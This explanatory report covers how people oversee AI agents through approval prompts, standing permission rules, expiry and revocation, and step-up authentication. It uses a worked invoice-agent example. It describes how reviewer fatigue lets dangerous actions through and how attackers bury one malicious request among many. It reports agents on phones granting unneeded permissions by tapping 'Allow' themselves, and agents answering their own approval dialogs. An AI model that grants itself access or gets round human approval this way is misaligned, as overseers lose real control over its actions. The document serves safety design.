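The share of dangerous requests probably explains part of the spread. Someone who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep looking, while most of Anthropic's testers had approved one harmless command after another. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also had nothing to do except judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task. People make worse security decisions when a prompt interrupts other work. And a sentence such as "post publicly that the user is traveling" is easier to understand than a shell command.

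How a study defines danger matters at least as much. In Yan's study, people approved the public post 20.6% of the time, but 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. These two rates differ by more than the three studies' averages do, so different test actions could have reversed the studies' order.

No experiment in this group isolates any of these causes. The 13.6% catch rate is best understood as applying to obvious dangers that are rare, technical and unexpected, in work that isn't the reviewer's own. Dangerous payments would also be rare for a bookkeeper, but she would know the names and amounts. Her catch rate could well be higher, but nobody has measured it.

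### A model of limited attention

If each approval uses up some of a person's attention, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simulated reviewer. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous request after answering *n* requests is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can answer before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to the twenty-fifth request, half of the dangers by the fiftieth, and only 20% from the sixty-fifth on.

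Turan combined this reviewer with a filter that gives each action a risk score and asks about any action above a threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review. A low one exhausts the reviewer, who then approves them herself. On a set of 125 coding actions, the safest setting lay between the extremes:

| Capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through when asking about everything |
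|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest shares of actions to ask a person about are high because about two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. An invoice agent's requests are nearly all harmless, so a good filter should be able to send a much smaller share of them to a person.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a filter that flagged 88% of routine actions for human review let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A filter that flagged 26% let no attacks through until there were about 100 harmless actions. Anyone who can email the invoice agent could try this by sending many ordinary bills before a false one.

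These results come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from human reviewers, and Turan says the advantage of asking less follows from that assumption. A single author also labeled all the actions. Anthropic's trial supports the assumption that catch rates fall with repetition, but its testers started at about 17%, far below the model's 100%. In a second simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the ranking of policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

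### A worked example with 200 actions

Suppose the invoice agent proposes 200 actions in one long session. Two are dangerous, and they are equally likely to come at any point. Assume the bookkeeper catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. These rates come from Anthropic's testers and may not fit her or her work.

If the software asks about every action, a quarter of the dangers fall in the first 50 requests and the rest come later. On average she catches

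2 × (0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5%) = 0.16 dangerous actions.

Now suppose a filter selects ten actions for her to review and lets the others run. Assume it finds 90% of the dangers, roughly as automated review did in Anthropic's trial. With only ten requests, she stays at the early rate and catches

2 × 90% × 17% ≈ 0.31.

The bookkeeper catches nearly twice as many dangers with one-twentieth of the work. Asking her about everything gives an average catch rate of 8%, so even a filter that finds just over 8/17, or about 47%, of the dangers would improve on that. On the ambiguous tasks that Yang and colleagues used, however, Claude Code's reviewer found 46% and Codex's found 7%. With a filter that found 46%, she would catch about as many dangers as she would by answering all 200 requests, and with one that found 7%, she would catch far fewer.

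Even with the good filter, about 1.7 of the two dangerous actions still go through, mostly because she approves what the filter has correctly picked out. Two changes would help more than a better filter:

| Policy | Requests she answers | Dangerous actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200 | 200 | 0.16 |
| Ask about the ten selected | 10 | 0.31 |
| Ask about the ten, with a dialog that raises her catch rate to 75.8% | 10 | 1.36 |
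| Block the ten without asking | 0 | 1.80 |

The 75.8% catch rate comes from volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' ledger in a study where half the requests were malicious, so it is probably too high for this case. Still, the bookkeeper would have time for a demanding dialog on ten requests. At the volunteers' median speeds, ten ledger decisions take under six minutes, compared with 54 minutes for 200 conventional prompts.

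Blocking all ten stops the most danger, but about eight are legitimate, and some may be bills the firm has to pay. The bookkeeper's approval is useful mainly for letting the legitimate ones through. Claude Code and Codex make blocking less disruptive by telling the agent why the reviewer refused, so it can look for a safer way to finish the task.

The example assumes that knowing a filter chose these ten actions doesn't make the bookkeeper more suspicious, though it might. Some evidence suggests the effect would be small. In another group in Yan's study, a model removed eight of the 18 prompts and left all seven cases of overreach for people to judge. People approved 46.1% of the overreach cases, compared with 40.3% when they had to answer every prompt. Those sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, so they don't show what would happen over 200 actions.

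### Replacing the reviewer or supporting her

The case for automating review is that it catches more dangerous actions and saves people time. A model doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's trial it caught six and a half times as many dangerous commands as people did. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and automated review approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it rejected, the agent found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask a person about three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these interruptions are a security risk because they drive frustrated users to switch off the sandbox altogether.

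*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws a different lesson from people's failures, arguing that developers make users supervise agents without designing for what supervision requires. A user has to do her own work while following an agent that produces steps faster than she can read them. Since the agent is usually right, she gets less practice at the task and loses track of what is going on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

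Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users may then check even less carefully. This is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that it has happened with approval prompts.

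Their remedies change both the software and the job. The bookkeeper could write down what she expects to pay a supplier before she sees the agent's figure, so that it doesn't sway her. The software could check routine facts automatically and group related payments. The firm could limit how long she reviews without a break, have her process some invoices without the agent to keep her skills up, and make sure she isn't under pressure to approve as many payments as possible.

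They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as it goes. The second is that better tools and explanations would be enough. They agree that both are necessary, but say that explanations can create false trust and can't cure the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated this and that training on careless approvals would work against it.

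Their diagnosis fits the evidence well. Anthropic tested people with the kind of prompt that Mitchell and colleagues criticize, and the ledger study shows that a better dialog can make a large difference. The remedies are less certain, because most of the support for them comes from other kinds of automation and the paper doesn't test them on people who approve agents' actions. Someone also has to pay for the breaks and the practice, whereas automated review comes with the product.

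The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to take over whatever doesn't need human judgment, and Anthropic wants people to review the most consequential changes. They differ on what happens to the reviewer between reviews. On Turan's model, a bookkeeper who sees three requests a month should be most alert for each one. If Bainbridge is right, she will be out of practice and may no longer know the suppliers well enough to notice a wrong one. Anthropic's trial and Yan's study can't settle this, because both tested people in single sessions and skills fade over months.

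The firm could measure the effect itself by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Every week or two, the software would slip in a false request, such as a payment to a known supplier at a changed account number, and cancel it whether or not the bookkeeper approved it. The share she refused would give an estimate of her catch rate for that kind of error, though collecting enough cases for a reliable figure would take months. After a miss, she could take a break or get some retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use them against the person they are meant to help.

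## How single approvals turn into lasting permissions

A standing permission lets an agent act again without a person reviewing each request. If a later request is dangerous, only some other check can stop it.

That loss may be smaller than it sounds, since the testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A rule that removes 50 harmless requests a day could give up little protection and leave the bookkeeper more attention for the rest. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what it covers, which is often far more than the action she was looking at when she created it.

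### From one answer to a rule

Suppose the agent asks to email a reminder to a customer and the bookkeeper chooses "don't ask again". A rule for that exact email would be useless, because the agent will never send it again. The software therefore has to fix some parts of the request and leave the others open. It might fix the tool and the recipient, which permits any email to this customer, or only the tool, which permits any email to anyone.

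From then on, the software checks each new request against its saved rules and runs any request that matches. It checks only the parts that the rule specifies, which don't include the bookkeeper's reason for agreeing. The rule works the same way after the agent gains access to payroll mail or reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction.

Claude Code applies this method to the text of shell commands. If a user picks "don't ask again" for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, Claude Code saves the pattern `npm test *` in the project's settings file, where the asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic, when a user approves a chain of commands this way, Claude Code saves up to five rules, one for each part that needed approval.

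### Why a rule for one program can cover almost anything

The reach of such a rule depends on where the open part begins:

| Rule | What the agent can run without asking |
|---|---|
| `git log *` | Only "git log" commands, which list a project's past changes |
| `git *` | Every command of the version-control program Git, including those that publish or discard work |
| `devbox run *` | Any command written after "devbox run", including one that deletes the current folder |
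| `python *` | Any program written in Python |

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The rule fixes only the word "python". The text after it determines what the command does, and can name a script or contain the code itself. A Python script can delete files, read saved passwords, upload data or start other software. Because the agent can also write scripts, it can take almost any action by creating a file and then running it.

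A second rule that forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, wouldn't stop every deletion, because a script can delete files without `rm` appearing in the request. Anthropic warns that its command rules match the text the agent writes and are not a security boundary around a program. It recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent phrases a command.

A product can be designed so that approving a prompt never creates the broadest rules. In January 2026, the blog post *Claude Code (Part 4)* showed that choosing "don't ask again" once saved a rule allowing every command that begins with `pwsh`, the program that runs PowerShell scripts. Anthropic's current guide describes a stricter standard, under which Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can display everything it would allow. Many users still write broader rules by hand.

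### How common broad permissions are

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything, or only of those who wrote rules, in which case about half did.

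Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point worked in bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is a poor measure of risk because it counts a person who once saved `npm test *` the same as one who never sees a prompt. It is more informative that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions mode. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, and a few heavy users could account for many of them.

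These figures predate auto mode becoming the default. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the reviewing model. But it leaves those rules in the settings file, and they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

People also hand over more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step.

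This is a reasonable reading, and some of the extra freedom may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while people intervened less often per session. But the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. The interruptions are also weak evidence of safety monitoring, since people most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting works for a long programming task that someone is watching, but a payment may be complete before the bookkeeper notices it.

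### Trust and fatigue look the same

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about their reasons for granting or refusing an agent access. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly all of the 107 (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. Most were also more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when the access had clear bounds (81.3%). Most were less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or do something that didn't fit the task (67.3%). More than half (58.9%) would never give an agent their email or other personal information, and refusing that access would stop the invoice agent at its first stage.

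Whether a request fits the task can change from one hour to the next, but a saved rule like `python *` allows it either way. The people who save such rules may well care whether each request fits, but they no longer get the chance to judge it.

A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Trust played a part as well as fatigue and haste, since 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. The software receives the same click whether the user is trusting, tired or hurried, so Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as wanting the system to make the same decision in future. These figures are self-reported by volunteers and probably understate the carelessness.

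Some researchers nevertheless want software to learn from users' past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will share a piece of data. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, and its predictions for users with no history were right 66.9% of the time. People's choices in the study depended strongly on the context but were consistent within it, which is a good reason to limit each rule to one context.

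The 94.4% figure measures how often predictions matched people's choices, not whether those choices were good. If a tired bookkeeper approves everything, a model that always predicts "approve" will be perfectly accurate and catch no mistakes. This result is therefore compatible with Salerno and colleagues' concern. Prediction is safest where people made the original choices with some care, but a log of clicks doesn't record how carefully they chose.

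### When people write the rules in advance

People can also set the rules before the agent starts work, so that the system doesn't learn from approvals they click when tired. Yan tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

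One group approved every action, and another answered only the requests a model passed on. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval for every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
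| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They didn't reliably save time either.

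Even the drop in prompts was due only in small part to the rules. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for everyone in the third group. That left at most 13 prompts, and the rules removed only about two of those.

They removed so few because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent makes a request. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

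The broad categories explain part of this reluctance to decide. Before the simulated day, participants judged two example actions in each category, and in 66 of 140 cases they answered the two differently. "Ask" is a sensible rule for someone who wants one purchase and not another. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for reading private data, where every action turned out to be overreach. "Never" would have blocked only overreach, though they couldn't have known that in advance. Participants also approved overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule brought one up.

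The approval rates in the table's fourth row need more caution than the blocking rates. Yan hadn't planned that analysis as a test before collecting the data, so it is exploratory and can suggest explanations but not confirm them. The groups also saw different prompts. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven overreach actions, while each person in the third saw only those their own rules left open. For example, someone who had set "never" for private data wasn't asked about that action, though she might have refused it. Leaving out such people would by itself raise the approval rate among those who remained.

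It can't account for the whole difference. Of all 245 overreach actions in the third group, including those that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% ran, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show this.

The result comes from a single simulated day with no real money or mail. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended. The difference is similar among the original participants, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them wrote rules. The experiment is good evidence against expecting four broad rules to protect people by themselves, but not against rules that clearly decide whether an action is allowed. The few "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, along with 11 that the tasks required.

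Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so the bookkeeper's sense of control would be a poor guide to whether her rules work.

### Narrow scopes, expiry and spending caps

A better standing permission would be narrower. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each grant name the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and which approvals the agent still needs. For the invoice agent, the grant might allow payments to Miller Ltd at a specified account number, up to €500 at a time and €1,500 in any seven days, for the next 12 weeks, and bar the agent from passing the permission to other agents. The paper does not test this format, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

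*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, software that offers people a choice of bounded permissions instead of a single switch for a whole tool. In a study with 16 participants, people chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often when the permission had such bounds, and 15 preferred ConLeash to the ordinary switch. This suggests that people will commit to a rule in advance if the software drafts a narrow one for them, an option Yan's participants didn't have. The study measured how willing people were to grant lasting permissions, not how well the bounds protected them. Granting such permissions more often is an improvement only if the bounds cover what matters, such as a supplier's account number as well as its name.

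*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests expiring permissions with Portico, a program that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions when the part of the task that needs them is done. In one example, the agent has to change a second file to finish its work. It requests access, Portico grants it under a rule written beforehand, and the permission ends when the tests pass. In the main comparison, Portico refused all ten later attempts to reuse an expired permission, while a version that gave the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. Both completed the same tasks.

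The test shows that the mechanism works and didn't hinder these agents. It doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions, because that second version was bound to allow the reuse. Someone still has to write down which event ends each permission. For the bookkeeper, access to the audit files could end when the auditor signs off, which fits the need better than a fixed date. The tests involved no people, so they can't show whether she would reconsider a permission that came up for renewal or renew it out of habit.

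A spending cap limits the firm's losses even when nobody is watching, provided that the bank or payment service enforces it and the agent can't raise it. If the cap is €1,500 in any seven days and the permission expires after 12 weeks, the firm can lose at most €18,000 before the permission ends. A cap doesn't prevent harms that involve no spending, such as a leaked customer list.

### Taking a permission back

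The obvious remedy for a rule that turns out too broad is to revoke it, but designers often leave that option out. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals update their policy based on a user's decisions but give her no way to undo the update.

Commercial products did better on the whole, with the exception of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. When Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June 2026, they found no way in the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when a user reopened them. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user can list and delete rules while the agent is working, and the change applies from its next tool call.

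Deleting a rule doesn't necessarily end the access it gave. *AC4A* (2026) notes that permissions in its system can overlap, so removing one leaves whatever access the other still covers. If the bookkeeper has allowed the agent to read October's invoices and, separately, all of this year's, the agent can still read October's after she deletes the October rule. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action takes priority over every rule that allows it, so she can add one deny rule instead of finding and deleting each old permission.

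Timing also makes revocation difficult. Santos-Grueiro notes that when several actions run at once, revocation stops only new approvals unless the software rechecks the permission immediately before each action takes effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) extends the problem to delegated work. If the invoice agent has handed Friday's payments to a second agent, withdrawing the first agent's permission must also stop the second from using it. The bookkeeper needs to know which payments have already gone out, and a message reading only "permission removed" could mislead her.

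### Friction on the grant

One lasting permission can replace hundreds of prompts, so it makes sense to put more effort into it than into any single approval. If the agent sends 50 reminders a week and asks before each one, the user will face 600 prompts over 12 weeks. At the 16-second median for conventional prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, answering them would take more than two and a half hours, far longer than five minutes spent on a careful rule.

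Those minutes would be most useful if the software used them to show the bookkeeper what she was about to allow. Yan suggests previewing typical actions before a person chooses "ask" and estimating how often the prompts would return. The software could do something similar for "allow" by listing last month's requests that the new rule would have approved, with any she had refused at the top. Yan also suggests that the software look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as one covering a single recipient. The bookkeeper would still make the decision, which partly answers the worry about software learning from the clicks of tired users.

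Yan didn't test these ideas, and requiring extra effort at this point could backfire. Participants in the experiment already had a separate step for setting rules, and most used it to put off the decision. A more demanding step might lead to even more "ask" rules. It might also drive people to switch prompts off altogether. Anthropic says permission fatigue was leading engineers at the payroll company Gusto to do this before it adopted auto mode. Broader permissions should therefore take more effort to grant, so that allowing reminders to one customer takes a click and allowing every email takes some work.

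A firm can also keep its most important approval prompts in place when someone later grants the agent broader permissions. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permission modes, an explicit "ask" rule still applies in bypassPermissions mode. If the firm sets such a rule for its payment tool, the bookkeeper will still see payment requests after someone has turned off nearly all other prompts. The rule covers only that tool, so the firm must also keep the bank credentials out of reach of any Python script the agent can run.

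## Step-up authentication: proving that a person approved

The dialog that an "ask" rule brings up for each payment can't show who clicked "Approve". Some agents work by looking at the screen and sending taps and clicks, so they could click the button themselves.

Step-up authentication is of little use if the agent could also have produced the required proof of identity. The best place to collect that proof is therefore a separate channel, meaning a device or screen that the agent cannot write to.

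### When the agent answers the pop-up

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents that operate Android phones respond to permission dialogs. In each of 67 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or looking up a contact, a realistic dialog appeared at the agent's third step. Each model ran each task four times, once with a request for a permission the task needed and three times with a request for one it didn't. During the alarm task, for example, the Clock app might ask to send notifications, which an alarm needs, or to use the microphone so that the owner could stop the alarm by voice. The agent was supposed to grant the first request and either refuse the second or leave it to the owner.

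None of the 1,072 trials involved an attacker. The agents still granted between a quarter and two-thirds of the permissions they didn't need:

| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with a four-step check | Unneeded, with a four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
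| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

In the last two columns, the instructions told the agent to check whether the task strictly required the permission, and to refuse if it didn't. That nearly eliminated the unneeded grants, but the agents also refused most of the permissions they needed. A gentler, one-sentence reminder worked better for some models. With it, Gemini's unneeded grants fell to 22.7% and it still granted 94.0% of the needed permissions, whereas GPT-5 granted only 34.9%.

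The agents' decisions also depended on their current task. The Calendar app asked for the owner's contacts in order to share playlists, which is an unusual purpose for a calendar app. Agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials when they were working on a music task and in 43 of 56 when they were working on a calendar task.

Newer models have replaced these four, and the "unneeded" permissions include small conveniences that some owners would welcome, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Whatever the percentages, when an agent taps "Allow", the phone treats the tap as the owner's decision, and the app keeps the permission until somebody revokes it. The study suggests moving permission decisions from the agent to a separate layer that approves clear low-risk cases and refers the rest to the user, but it doesn't build or test one.

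### Proof that the agent cannot supply

Asking for a new login doesn't help if the agent can complete the login. The invoice agent reads the firm's mailbox, so a one-time code the bank emails there doesn't prove that the bookkeeper approved. A code sent by text has the same weakness if her phone copies messages to the computer, and so does a password the browser fills in automatically.

A fingerprint, or a security key that works only when somebody touches it, is better because a person has to be at the device. A phone the agent can't access is better still, because it also lets the bookkeeper read the payee and the amount on a screen the agent can't alter. If the agent operates the phone itself, as the agents in the permission study do, the phone is no longer a separate channel and the proof has to come from something else.

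### A payment, step by step

Three existing standards can let a person approve the invoice agent's payment after it has been refused. All three build on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person authorize a program to act on her account without giving it her password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request, and the service checks the token before acting on the request.

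Suppose the bookkeeper logged in at 9 a.m., and at 3 p.m. the agent tries to pay €1,900 to Miller Ltd.

1. The agent's software sends the payment request with the token from the morning's login.
2. The bank finds the login too old for a payment of this size and refuses. Under the standard by Bertocci and Campbell (RFC 9470), the refusal carries a specific error code for insufficient authentication. It can also give the greatest acceptable age of the login in seconds, the kinds of login the bank would accept, or both.
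3. The software asks the bank's login server for a new approval and includes the details of the payment in separate fields for the type of action, the amount, the currency, and the payee's name and account number. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an internet standard from 2023, defines the format.
4. The login server contacts the bookkeeper's phone directly. This is backchannel authentication, which the OpenID Foundation standardized under the name CIBA. The software gets a reference number and waits, while the phone displays the payment and asks for her fingerprint.
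5. If she approves, the login server issues a new token for this payment. The software repeats its request with the new token, and the bank compares the token with the payment before sending the money. If she refuses or doesn't respond in time, the software gets no token.

The first standard alone would be a weak safeguard for payments. It would show that the bookkeeper had logged in again, but if the token carried a general permission to pay, the agent could then pay any bill until the token expired. The structured details in step 3 prevent this if the bank enforces them.

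The bank also has to check that the login behind the new token met its demands. WorkOS's *RFC 9470 explained* (2026) points out that the maximum age is a requirement, while the kind of login is only a request. A login server could therefore return a token based on a weaker login than the bank wanted.

CIBA lets the requesting software add a short message for the phone to display, so that the bookkeeper can match it with the request on her computer. If the agent writes that message, the agent's words appear in a place she has reason to trust. It is safer for the phone to build its display from the structured fields, because the bank will enforce those values.

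### Wider permission without a fresh login

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has its own procedure for asking for more authority. The current version is dated July 28, 2026, and Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was adding support for it across its Claude products.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes authority as scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token. The program that connects the agent to a tool should begin with only the scopes it needs. If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the tool's server should refuse and list all the missing scopes together, so the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. The program then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing ones, and repeats the original request. It should retry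 only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

This fits the invoice agent's three stages well. The agent could start with a scope for reading mail, and its first attempt to send a document would trigger a request for a second scope. The bookkeeper would then decide whether to allow sending when the agent first needed it, instead of approving everything on the first day.

However, the scopes accumulate, because the program carries earlier ones forward to keep access it still needs. By the payment stage, a single token could let the agent read, send and pay. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects this rule with long-running work, in which an agent may need more privileges as it learns more about the task. The same revision explains how programs can request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without another login. Both rules reduce interruptions,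 but they also mean that the agent can have its broadest authority days after the bookkeeper last logged in.

The protocol calls this procedure the "Step-Up Authorization Flow", which differs from step-up authentication despite the similar name. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) explains the difference with the example of an agent that asks to delete a company's production database. The request goes through because the agent's token includes the necessary scope, which the user granted three hours earlier. The server has no standard way to ask for confirmation that the user is still there. MCP's authorization rules don't include any of the terms that Bertocci and Campbell's standard uses for the age and strength of a login.

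Confusing the two could do harm. If a program responds to an old login by requesting wider scopes, the agent gains authority because nobody was watching it. WorkOS sells login software that addresses this gap, so it has an interest in publicizing it, but the gap is easy to confirm from MCP's published list of supporting standards. WorkOS accepts that the omission was a deliberate choice to keep the protocol simple, and argues that MCP could add the missing terms without replacing its existing procedure.

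Even a well-timed request for a wider scope creates a standing permission. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) notes that OAuth records a person's consent once, when she grants the permission, and that the agent may use that permission hundreds of calls later in ways she never imagined.

Products also don't always implement the procedure. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that the tool displayed an error when a scope was missing but offered no way to approve it during the session. The user had to log out and go through consent again. This friction doesn't protect anyone, and it gives people a reason to grant every scope at the start.

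### A page outside the agent's software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a way to take a sensitive step out of the agent's reach. Under its *Elicitation* (2026), a server that needs something from the user during a task can have the agent's software display a form or send the user to a web page outside that software. Servers must use the web page, not a form, to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. What the user types there never enters the model's context.

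Before opening the page, the agent's software has to show the user the address's domain and get her consent. It then reports "accept" to the server, which means only that she agreed to open the page. She might still close it without approving anything, so the server has to check separately whether she finished.

The server must also check that the person logged in on the web page is the person whose agent made the request. This prevents an attack that WorkOS describes from the protocol's documentation, in which Alice starts a request and tricks Bob into opening the link. Bob completes the steps, believing the request is his, and his approval becomes attached to Alice's account.

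For risky actions, WorkOS recommends a single-use, short-lived approval tied to the user's verified identity, a hash of the exact operation, and a recent login. The identity and hash resemble the approval records of Bindschaedler and colleagues. MCP has no standard way to request a recent login, so a tool's supplier has to enforce it on its own web page.

A web page is a separate channel only if the agent can't operate the browser that displays it. The protocol's rules keep payment credentials away from the model, but an agent that controls the bookkeeper's browser could open the page and press the button. For payments, the page should therefore require something the browser can't supply, such as approval on the bookkeeper's phone.

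### Repeated requests and number matching

Approval by phone is vulnerable to repeated requests, because anyone who can trigger one request can trigger many. In September 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one. Security specialists call this push fatigue or MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue.

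Microsoft reported the same year that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If each further request had the same chance, an attacker who sent 50 requests would succeed about 39% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because some people become suspicious and call for help, or higher, because others will approve a request just to stop the notifications.

An agent could cause the same problem without any attacker. If the bookkeeper ignores a request during lunch and the agent treats the silence as a technical failure, it may keep sending requests. MCP's limit on retries would help if tool suppliers applied it to approvals as well as scopes. Under an optional defense in CIBA, the user's phone displays a request only if the requesting software supplies a code she has chosen. This stops strangers from triggering requests, but it doesn't stop an agent that has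 stored the code.

Number matching makes it harder to approve a login by reflex. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into her phone instead of pressing "Approve". When an attacker tries to log in as her, only he sees the number, so she would have to guess it to approve his login. A random guess at a two-digit number is right about once in 100 tries. Those odds don't measure how well the method protects people in practice, because an attacker can phone the user, pretend to be technical support, and read the number out. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for its Authenticator app's push requests in 2023.

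When an agent makes payments, number matching only shows that the request on the bookkeeper's phone belongs to the session on her screen. This rules out an outsider's login, but the number would still match if her own agent were about to pay the wrong account. The agent could also give her the correct number in a way that discourages her from checking further, such as "Please enter 47 on your phone to finish the invoices."

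It would be better to ask for a number that doesn't come from the agent. The bookkeeper could type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the firm's own records, and the bank would refuse the payment if they didn't match the account being paid. Software would compare the digits, so unlike the retyping that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested, this safeguard wouldn't depend on her seeing why a difference matters. It would work only if she took the digits from the records rather than from the invoice in front of her.

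### What each proof establishes

A payment approval can support three separate claims: that the right person gave it, that she approved this amount and payee, and that she understood what she was approving. Common authentication methods differ in how well they support the first two.

| How the bookkeeper approves | Could the agent have done it instead? | Does it cover only this payment? |
|---|---|---|
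| A click in a dialog on a screen the agent operates | Yes | Only if the software binds the click to the exact request |
| A code sent to the mailbox the agent reads | Yes | Only if the bank ties the code to the payment |
| A new login with her fingerprint | No | No, the agent can use the login for other payments |
| Approval on her own phone, with the payee and amount in structured fields | No, if it has no access to the phone | Yes, if the bank enforces the fields |

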